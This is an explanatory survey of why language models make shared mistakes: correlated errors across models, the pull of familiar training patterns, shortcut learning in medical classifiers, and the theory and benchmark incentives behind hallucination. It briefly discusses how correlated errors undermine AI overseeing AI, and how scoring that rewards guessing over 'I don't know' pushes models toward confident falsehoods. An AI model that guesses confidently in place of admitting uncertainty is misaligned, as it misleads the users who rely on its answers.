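Different models often give the same wrong answer, even though their developers use different data and methods, and this limits how much asking several of them can help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap in two large collections of multiple-choice results. In one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In the other, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the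 same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but models with neither in common also overlapped considerably. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no stated connection between them.

Comparison with random choice makes these figures look somewhat more striking than they are, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Ding's small comparison of GPT-4.1 with three Claude models accounted for which letters each model tends to choose when it is wrong. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions both missed, about twice the rate expected from those tendencies. Shared errors can be even more common in specialised fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question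 picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models have more errors in common, even when they come from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Better models may be converging on the same misconceptions. Faulty answer keys could also explain part of the trend. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining "errors" will come from questions where the key is wrong, and good models will all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

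Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, an answer they agree on is wrong only about 2% of the time. Now suppose both are wrong on 10% of questions, rather than the 4% expected if their errors were independent, and that they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. An answer they agree on is then wrong about 8% of the time.

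The hope that a large panel will be nearly infallible goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. It states that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how far nine models from seven families fall short of this ideal. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the average correlation r between the errors of k models into an equivalent number of independent votes:

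k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" are matters of judgement.

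Majority votes across models often do worse than the best model alone. In the Colombian study, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) found a similar gap with seven mostly older models, whose vote scored 88.6% against the best model's 95.3%. Correlated errors are part of the reason, but so is equal weighting, since the seven included models with accuracies of 63% and 68% whose votes counted as much as the best model's. When Nee and colleagues weighted each model by its record on other questions, the vote reached 96.2%, slightly better than the best model.

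On 99.8% of the questions, at least one of the seven models was right, a far higher share than voting achieves. Much of that 99.8% may be luck that no method of combining answers could identify, because the questions had four options and at least one of seven random guesses would be right 87% of the time.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) examined questions that every model gets wrong. If the final answer has to be one of the models' own answers, any method of choosing among them will fail on these questions. All 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were wrong on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems (5.2%). The rate was 12.7% on GPQA questions without listed options, where a lucky guess is much harder.

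Correlations between pairs of models don't reliably show how often all the models fail together. If three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and no two models' errors are correlated, all three could still fail together on anywhere from none to a quarter of the questions. For MATH-500, a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted a rate of about 2%, less than half the real one.

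Asking different models can still be more informative than asking one model repeatedly. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared ways of choosing among 12 candidate solutions that one large Qwen3 model produced for each problem. Choosing by agreement with other models beat self-consistency on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points. This is compatible with the poor results for voting panels, because the comparison is with one model's repeated answers, which can all share the same misconception, rather than with the best model available.

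How much a different model adds depends on its accuracy as well as its independence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they do so individually at rates p and q, and their errors have correlation r, the joint rate is:

p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2%, while halving both error rates and keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

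Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the judgements of 15 open models about claims from each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

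## How do common patterns in training data lead to wrong answers?

Different language models often make the same mistakes, and one likely cause is that they learn from much the same text. If that text links two things very often, a model may give the familiar answer even when the question rules it out.

Bayes' rule shows how this happens. For two candidate answers, A and B:

odds of A over B = (how many times more common A is) × (how many times better A fits the evidence)

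Suppose a smudged word looks five times more like "form" than "from", but "from" is 100 times more common in the kind of text being read. The odds are then 100 ÷ 5, or 20 to 1, in favour of "from", so a reader who guesses "from" will be right in about 95% of such cases.

The same calculation, which multiplies a text's fit by its frequency, can go wrong when frequency has no bearing on the question. For example, a message in a simple cipher has only one correct decoding. A perfect decoder would give every other sentence a fit of zero, so it would not matter how common those sentences were. But a model that decodes the cipher imperfectly might give the correct sentence a fit of 0.9 and a wrong one a fit of 0.01. If the wrong sentence is 1,000 times more common, the odds of the correct sentence to the wrong one are 90 to 1,000, and the correct sentence gets a probability of about 8%.

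In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used this argument to predict where language models would fail. They assume that a system trained to predict text will tend to behave as if it carried out the calculation, whether or not it does.

### Ciphers and counting

Their main example was rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. To vary the probability of the answer, they took 100 sentences from a news site, swapped some words for unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The decoding procedure is the same for all three. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in 2023 on this and two similar tasks. The counting figures come from Ku and colleagues.

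| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Counting letters (30 or 29 of them) | 97% | 17% |

The counting result is striking because 29 letters are no harder to count than 30. People simply write the number 30 more often.

GPT-4's wrong answers also tended to be more ordinary than the right ones. It decoded the name "Annathon" as "Annabeth". When decoding a rarer cipher that shifts each letter 12 places, it turned a sentence about something that wasn't exactly planned from the beginning into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Poor spelling does not explain such errors, since GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly.

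Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. McCoy and colleagues mostly asked for answers without step-by-step reasoning, and such reasoning can raise accuracy a great deal. Their results therefore show which questions were harder for the model, not the best it could do.

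A year later, the same team tested an early version of o1, the first OpenAI model trained specifically to reason before answering, and found much higher accuracy overall (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show...*). On the original tests, o1 did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones. For instance, it scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters.

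A difference returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. The probability of the answer also still had a large effect, with o1's accuracy on ciphers ranging from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable. o1 also tended to write more reasoning before giving an improbable answer, which suggests that the extra reasoning partly made up for the difficulty.

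McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The reasoning is itself generated text, so it may go wrong where the correct wording is improbable, and a model choosing between lines of reasoning may favour the one whose conclusion looks more plausible. A model that writes and runs a short decoding program would avoid both problems, because the program applies the same steps to every sentence.

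### Walking to the car wash

Tests of newer models have mostly moved from ciphers to ordinary questions. In a February 2026 social media post, four chatbots were asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only five of the 53 models in a follow-up test answered correctly every time.

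This is probably because people nearly always recommend walking when a destination is 50 metres away. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) treat this as one case of a general problem, in which a model can state the relevant facts but follows a more familiar association. They built TrapQA, a set of tests, to distinguish these errors from those caused by missing knowledge.

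The first part of TrapQA asks a model to choose between two similar scientists. Hu and colleagues compared the Wikipedia-linked profiles of 9,090 scientists, with names removed, and kept the most similar pairs. For each pair, Google's Gemini then wrote a description that fitted both people, followed by one fact that ruled out one of them. For example, one description fits both Albert Einstein and the physicist Edward Witten until it adds that the person never won the Nobel Prize in Physics, which makes Witten the correct answer.

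The researchers asked each model, in separate conversations, whether Einstein had won the prize and whether Witten had. If a model answered both correctly but still chose Einstein, it had failed to use a fact it could supply when asked directly. The test had 2,925 questions, and the models could not search the web.

| Model and setting | Error rate | Error rate when both probe answers were right | Share of errors made despite two right probe answers |
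|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.1% | 2.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 6.2% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 7.9% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 19.0% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55% |

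In six of the eight configurations, more than half the errors came on questions where the model had answered both probes correctly. These shares probably overstate the models' knowledge somewhat, because a model can get a yes-or-no question right by luck. But a model that always says yes or always says no will get one probe wrong, since the two have opposite answers.

A second comparison supports the same conclusion. When the researchers included both scientists' profiles in the question, six configurations made no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The models could therefore compare two sets of facts when given both, but they had more trouble recalling the deciding fact unprompted when the question contained a misleading description. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, GPT slightly and Gemini not at all.

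All eight configurations failed the same ten questions, including one that asked them to choose between the Nobel-winning chemists Jennifer Doudna and Frances Arnold. If their errors had been independent, the chance of all eight failing even one question together would have been below one in 10,000. Hu and colleagues attribute these failures to associations that the models share. A few might also come from mistakes in the profiles, since every model would then be marked wrong for giving the true answer.

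The second part of TrapQA has 500 questions about everyday choices, like the car wash question. In one, a mechanic is waiting at a ramp to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the user asks whether to bring the tractor or walk there. The number of wrong answers was 18 (3.6%) for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 44 (8.8%) for GPT-5.2, 81 (16.2%) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 182 (36.4%) for DeepSeek's chat model. On 211 questions, at least one model answered incorrectly. The ranking of the models is less reliable than the general pattern, because Gemini helped write the scientist questions, while GPT wrote the everyday ones and Claude checked them.

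### Does the question shift the balance?

Hu and colleagues also offer a theorem about when the familiar answer wins. In simplified form:

odds of the wrong answer over the right one ≥ roughly F × S

F is how many times more often the misleading pattern occurs in the training data than the correct one. S compares how strongly each pattern leads to its answer. Under the theorem's assumption that both are at least 1, the wrong answer is at least as probable as the right one.

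The theorem assumes that once the question has named two candidates, the rest of its wording favors neither one. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, this sets the second factor, the fit to the evidence, to 1. Only the prior is left to decide the answer, so the assumption already contains most of the conclusion.

Taken literally, the assumption would also mean that a model picks the same scientist from a pair regardless of the description. Gemini chose correctly about 97% of the time, so the descriptions must usually have a large effect. Hu and colleagues accept that the assumption often fails. They say it applies when the two cues, such as a short distance and a car wash, rarely appeared together in training, so the model never learned which should take priority.

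They also prove a weaker result that takes the question's wording into account. Suppose the wording can multiply or divide the weight of each pattern by at most B. At best, it multiplies the correct pattern's weight by B and divides the misleading one's by B, which changes the odds by a factor of B². With B = 10, the misleading pattern is sure to outweigh the correct one only if it is more than 100 times as common. This version is more believable, but it is of little use for any particular question unless someone can measure B.

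In a closely related measurement, Li and colleagues asked seven open models the car-wash question at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They recorded the log-odds of walking, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "walk" to that of "drive". They repeated this for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible at short distances. If the need for the car determined the answer, the models would output "drive" at every distance in the car-wash question. If it had no effect, the log-odds would be the same for both trips.

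The preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both trips, but the car wash lowered the log-odds of walking by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. The question does shift the balance, so the strong assumption is false for these models, but the shift is often too small. If a model gives walking log-odds of 8 for a nearby coffee shop and the car wash lowers them by 5, the remaining 3 still means a 95% probability of "walk". At a distance where the log-odds for the coffee shop are only 4, the same shift leaves a 73% probability of "drive".

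Six of the seven models recommended walking to a car wash 100 metres away, and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving at every distance. The need for the car influenced it hardly more than it influenced the others, but it only weakly favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift towards driving was enough to change its answer.

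The evidence for the role of training frequency is weaker than the evidence for the role of the question. Nobody outside the companies that make commercial models can count patterns in the training data, so Hu and colleagues used each scientist's fame instead, measured from their Wikipedia page. If models simply chose the more familiar name, they should make more errors when the wrong scientist is the more famous one, but all eight configurations made fewer. With low thinking, Claude's error rate was 17% when the wrong scientist was more famous and 34% otherwise.

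Hu and colleagues conclude that models are misled by links between a person and a particular award, job or institution, not by fame in general. They may be right, but they did not measure how often such links occur. Another explanation is that models have learned more about famous people, and so can more easily recall the fact that rules a famous candidate out. This fits their finding that, among questions where a model got only one probe right, it made more errors if the missed probe would have eliminated the wrong scientist. For GPT-5.2 with high thinking, the error rate was 46% in those cases and 32% in the others.

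### Right answers for the wrong reason

As GPT-OSS-120B shows, a model that answers "drive" may not have taken the car into account and may just favour the cautious option. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement, just as going to the car wash to buy a gift card removes the need for the car. Human raters chose the more demanding option, such as driving, 96% of the time when it was necessary and 10% of the time when it was not. The corresponding figures were 100% and 18% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 92% and 31% for GPT-5.4.

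All ten models in this test applied requirements that didn't exist more often than they missed real ones, so a test of only trick questions would overstate their ability. Requirements for an object to be present remained the hardest. On average, the models chose correctly 73% of the time for these and at least 92% of the time for every other type. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

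Error rates are much higher on harder questions. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Each impossible step was surrounded by numbers that made the request look like a calculation problem. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to go along with it in 55% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 46%. The researchers kept rewriting questions until a strong model failed on them, so these rates don't represent everyday use. Models gave worse answers to questions that contained more numbers.

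Some responses in this test mentioned the problem and then carried out the request anyway. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did so on 44% of the requests and correctly declined only 27%. When Wu and colleagues later asked the models for the relevant facts without the distracting task, the models could often give them. This agrees with the scientist probes. All these tests predate the models leading companies released in autumn 2026.

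The wording of a prompt can greatly change how often a model answers correctly. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times in each of several formats. The model never gave the correct answer, "drive", when given the question alone, but did so 85% of the time when told to set out the situation, task, action and result first. The follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that the same instructions worked in all 100 trials on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but in at most 30% of trials when they were part of a longer prompt like one a commercial product might use.

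It is less clear whether such instructions improve reasoning in general. Li and colleagues used their paired questions to test three of them on four models. Only one of the 12 pairings of instruction and model produced a reliable improvement, of about four percentage points. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first barely changed its accuracy on questions with a hidden requirement, and made it more likely to apply the requirement to questions where it was absent. An instruction that fixes the car-wash question may therefore work partly by making "drive" more likely whether or not the car is needed.

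### When the training data are wrong

In the examples so far, the common pattern was generally true but misleading in one case. Training data also contain false statements, and whether a model can still learn the truth depends partly on how those false statements relate to each other.

Krestnikov (2026) studied this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small language models from scratch on mathematics. Each of 5,000 problems appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, while in another all the errors for each type of problem followed a single false rule.

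The models gave almost as much probability to solutions that followed the consistent false rule as to correct ones. The correct solutions received between 43% and 49% of the combined probability, depending on the size of the model. They fell short of 50% mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, which raises a text's probability. In a similar test on Wikipedia text, where the same substitution was made throughout (every "France" became "Japan", for example), the true version also had no advantage.

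Random errors seemed to do much worse. The largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, rated the correct solution as more probable than the wrong solution from the training data 87% of the time. But this comparison is biased towards the truth. Suppose half the solutions to a type of problem are correct and identical, while the other half contain ten different errors in equal numbers. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each error 5%. It rates the correct solution as more probable in every comparison, even though the errors together have half the probability.

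Krestnikov tested this by increasing the number of false rules while keeping the total amount of false data the same. The table gives the results for the smallest model.

| Number of false rules | Comparisons the correct answer wins | Correct answer's share of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 48% |
| 2 | 79% | 48% |
| 3 | 83% | 42% |
| 5 | 86% | 42% |
| 10 | 90% | 39% |

Adding a second rule raised the correct answer's success rate in comparisons by 32 points, even though its probability did not increase, because the false answers split their half of the probability between them. The later fall in the correct answer's share is partly an artefact of the calculation. A small model also gives some probability to wrong answers it has never seen, and the calculation counts more of these as the number of rules grows.

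The split still affects what a user sees. In the ten-error example, a program that always returns the most probable answer would be right every time, and a vote over many samples would almost always be right, but a single random sample would be wrong half the time. This may be why models trained on random errors solved more problems under greedy decoding (53% at the largest size in the main experiment) than models trained on a consistent false rule (36%).

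When random errors were as common as correct solutions, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, somewhat more than the 50% that copying the frequencies in the training data would give. With four random errors for every correct solution, it gave the correct one 36%, compared with 20% from copying. So training can filter out some random errors, but far less than the direct comparisons suggest.

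In the first version of the study, Krestnikov explained such filtering by compression. A set of random errors takes more information to describe than one rule, so a model under pressure to compress its data should favour the simpler, true system. Krestnikov has since withdrawn this as a finding, because making a false rule longer to describe did not increase the truth's share. The share depended instead on whether the model could predict which error would appear. In models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, it was 54% to 57% when the errors were drawn at random, and 43% to 45% when a visible digit in the problem determined which error followed.

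A false rule also has more effect when it is more common. When 60% of the solutions followed a consistent false rule, the model favoured the false answer in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% it did so in 90%. These were small models without post-training, and a mathematical rule is much more uniform than a popular myth. Still, the results suggest that a misconception many websites repeat in the same form is more likely to cause wrong answers than a larger variety of unrelated mistakes. Facts too rare to form a pattern cause a different kind of error.

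### Shortcuts in image and medical classifiers

Familiar patterns can also outweigh evidence in a picture. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, showed altered versions of well-known images to models that accept both pictures and text. In one, the three-stripe Adidas logo had a fourth stripe. The models counted features such as the stripes correctly only 17% of the time on average. Removing the backgrounds raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, so the familiar setting probably helped prompt the usual answer.

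Classifiers have a related problem called shortcut learning. A classifier learns any feature that helps predict the labels in its training data, even if the feature is unrelated to what its developers want it to detect. A well-known example comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, a 2018 study in which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues combined X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where about 34% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did.

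A neural network could tell which of the two institutions an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, using clues such as the metal markers that technicians place in the frame. Knowing the institution helped lower the log loss. The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.86 on the combined data. The trained classifier reached 0.93 on new images from the same two institutions, but only 0.82 on images from Indiana University, where the hospital clue no longer helped.

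Removing a known shortcut does not always solve the problem. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues studied classifiers that used signs of a patient's race, sex or age when reading medical images. They could correct for this on data from the original hospitals, but the corrected models that were fairest on that data were often not the fairest at new hospitals.

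The move to Indiana is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it is used on. Distribution shift can also happen within one hospital over time. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a team led by Karandeep Singh at the University of Michigan counted alerts at 24 US hospitals from a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The daily number of alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Some of the extra alerts may have been justified, since Covid-19 can cause sepsis, but staff had to respond to alerts for a much larger share of their patients.

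Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, developed its sepsis prediction model on about 405,000 patient records from three health systems and reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*). At the alert threshold they examined, it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

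Distribution shift probably explains only part of the gap. The two sets of figures were based on different definitions of sepsis, and Epic's model used some of the doctors' own orders, such as antibiotics, as inputs. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by detecting that suspicion. A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), supports this explanation. When the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors had shown signs of suspecting sepsis, the model did about as well as chance.

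Epic released a revised version in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' records before using it. Local training addresses differences between hospitals, but doctors everywhere order tests and drugs for the patients they are already worried about, so it cannot by itself remove the shortcut this creates in every hospital's records.

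## Why do language models guess instead of saying they do not know?

A model can't learn a pattern from a fact that appears once or never in its training data, so when asked about it, the model can only guess or decline to answer. In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three gave wrong answers instead of declining. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain.

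Plausible but false statements like these are called hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain them in two parts. Learning to predict text leads to false statements even if every sentence in the training data is true. Post-training could then teach a model to say "I don't know", but developers compare models mainly on tests where that answer scores no better than a wrong one. The paper, published in *Nature*, revises their 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four authors have worked at OpenAI.

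### Writing true statements and recognising them

The first part rests on a proof that writing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. A base model gives every text a probability, so it can be used to classify statements by labeling those above some cut-off true and the rest false. If this classifier makes many mistakes, the model must also write many falsehoods.

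To measure the classifier, Kalai and colleagues imagine a test. Half of its statements come from the same source as the training data, which they assume to be free of errors, and the other half are false statements picked at random. They prove that:

err ≥ 2 × err_class − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement written by the model is false.
- err_class is the share of the test statements that the classifier labels wrongly.
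- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements that are plausible enough to consider. The classifier's cut-off is 1/|E|.
- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the cut-off and the share of the training source that those statements make up.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, there are 365 possible statements about it, of which 364 are false, so the cut-off is 1/364. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the cut-off, so the classifier labels every date false. This is right for the false half of the test and wrong for the true half, so err_class is 0.5. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, and the model's real error rate is 364/365. Both round to 99.73%.

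The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test, in which each false statement has a share of 1/(2|E|). If the classifier labels a false statement true, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so the statement adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

The classifier can also label true statements false. Suppose the true statements below the cut-off make up 20% of the training source, which adds 10 percentage points to the classifier's error rate. If δ is zero, the model assigns 20% of its probability to statements below the cut-off, true and false combined. The true ones can account for very little of this, because they are few and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of the 20% goes to false statements.

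The bound forces errors only when δ is small, and training tends to make it small. Suppose the statements above the cut-off make up 80% of the training source, but the model gives them a total probability of only 70%. Scaling their probabilities up to total 80%, and the rest down to total 20%, would lower the average log loss by about 0.026, so training will tend to move the model that way. A small δ is a much weaker condition than calibration in the usual sense, because it compares two totals at a single cut-off. Even a model that gave every statement the same probability would meet it.

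A badly calibrated model can have a low error rate without violating the bound. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, gives the example of a model that always outputs "I don't know". Its classifier rejects almost every true statement, so 2 × err_class is close to 1. But δ is also close to 1, because people write "I don't know" far less often than the model does. The two terms cancel, so the bound allows an error rate of zero. The same is true of a model that only recites its training data. But training rewards predicting new text well, and both models would be very poor at that.

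### Facts that appear only once

No rule connects a person's name to their birthday, so a model can only learn the date by seeing it. Kalai and colleagues use an idea from the mathematician Alan Turing to estimate how many dates the model has missed. The chance that the next observation will be new is roughly the share of past observations that occurred exactly once.

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday is mentioned only once. About 20% of new mentions will be about people whose birthday is not in the data. A guess at one of these birthdays is right one time in 365, so a calibrated base model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthdays.

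Kalai and colleagues call the 20% the singleton rate, written sr. With N training examples and |E| wrong answers to each question, they prove that, with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, |E| is 364. If sr is 20%, δ is zero and N is 100 million, the guaranteed minimum is 18%. If N is only 1 million, the minimum falls below 8%, because the allowance for chance rises to nearly 12 percentage points. The 20% figure is therefore close to the guaranteed minimum only for very large collections of text.

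The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows that a calibrated model need not do much worse than this. The supplement describes a model that repeats every date it has seen, spreads its guesses evenly over the calendar for everyone else, and abstains at the same rate as the training data. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, its error rate would very probably be at most about 20.1%.

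The singleton rate is a share of mentions, not of people. If the other 800 mentions in the example were all about 50 celebrities, 200 of the 250 people, or 80%, would appear only once. The bound assumes that people ask about the same things that appear in the training data, in the same proportions. The error rate would be far above 20% for users who mostly asked about obscure people and almost zero for users who asked about Einstein.

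The proof treats each fact as completely arbitrary, but many real facts are partly predictable, and a model can do better on those. For example, a person's name is often a clue to their nationality. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted link between the singleton rate and hallucination.

Language models also hallucinate about facts that are not rare. They have often invented references, even though authors, libraries and journals mention most publications many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores such details less reliably than a database does. Other errors come from the way a model represents text. In a test described in the preprint, DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 each time. It receives the word as tokens such as "EEP", not as letters. DeepSeek-R1,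 which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

### Why counting right answers rewards guessing

The bound for base models does not determine how often chatbots must hallucinate, because chatbots also go through post-training, where developers can train them to abstain when unsure. The second part of the explanation is why developers have not done this more thoroughly.

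Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average by answering and nothing by abstaining. Any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". The same is true in reinforcement learning if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

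Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades responses from 1 to 10. "I don't know" may get a 3 or 4 because that answer does not help the user, while a fair response with some factual errors gets a 5 or 6.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model o4-mini was right on 24% of the questions, was wrong on 75%, and declined to answer 1%. A small GPT-5 model was right on 22%, was wrong on 26%, and declined to answer 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

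The small GPT-5 model was less accurate because it abstained, not because it knew less. Kalai and colleagues later reran both models with an instruction to guess when unsure. The GPT-5 model's abstention rate fell from 63% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

Guessing certainly raises accuracy scores, but it is less clear how much of today's hallucination results from this. OpenAI argues that evaluations motivate developers to build models that guess, rather than causing hallucinations directly. That seems plausible, since companies advertise these scores and use them to choose between versions of a model. One could test this directly by training otherwise identical models under the two kinds of scoring and comparing them, but Kalai and colleagues did not do so.

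### Making wrong answers costly

The obvious remedy is to deduct points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. A model with a probability c of being right can expect to score:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when c is greater than t, so the model should answer if its chance of being right exceeds t and abstain if it is lower. With t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. With t = 0.9, it is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. The table shows the expected score for answering.

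| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% sure should therefore answer if a wrong answer loses 3 points and abstain if it loses 9. A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a right answer, t points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong one.

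Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the SAT, an American university admissions test, used to have one. Kalai and colleagues build on this idea by proposing that tests state the penalty in the question, which they call an "open rubric", and that developers include it in well-known tests instead of adding more specialist tests of hallucination.

Stating the penalty matters because the right amount of caution depends on it. A model that answers whenever it is at least 50% sure is ideal under a penalty of 1, too cautious under no penalty and too bold under a penalty of 9. If the question does not mention the penalty, the model cannot adjust, and test designers have to agree on one level of caution for every use, even though a wrong acronym does little harm and a wrong weight limit for a lift could be dangerous.

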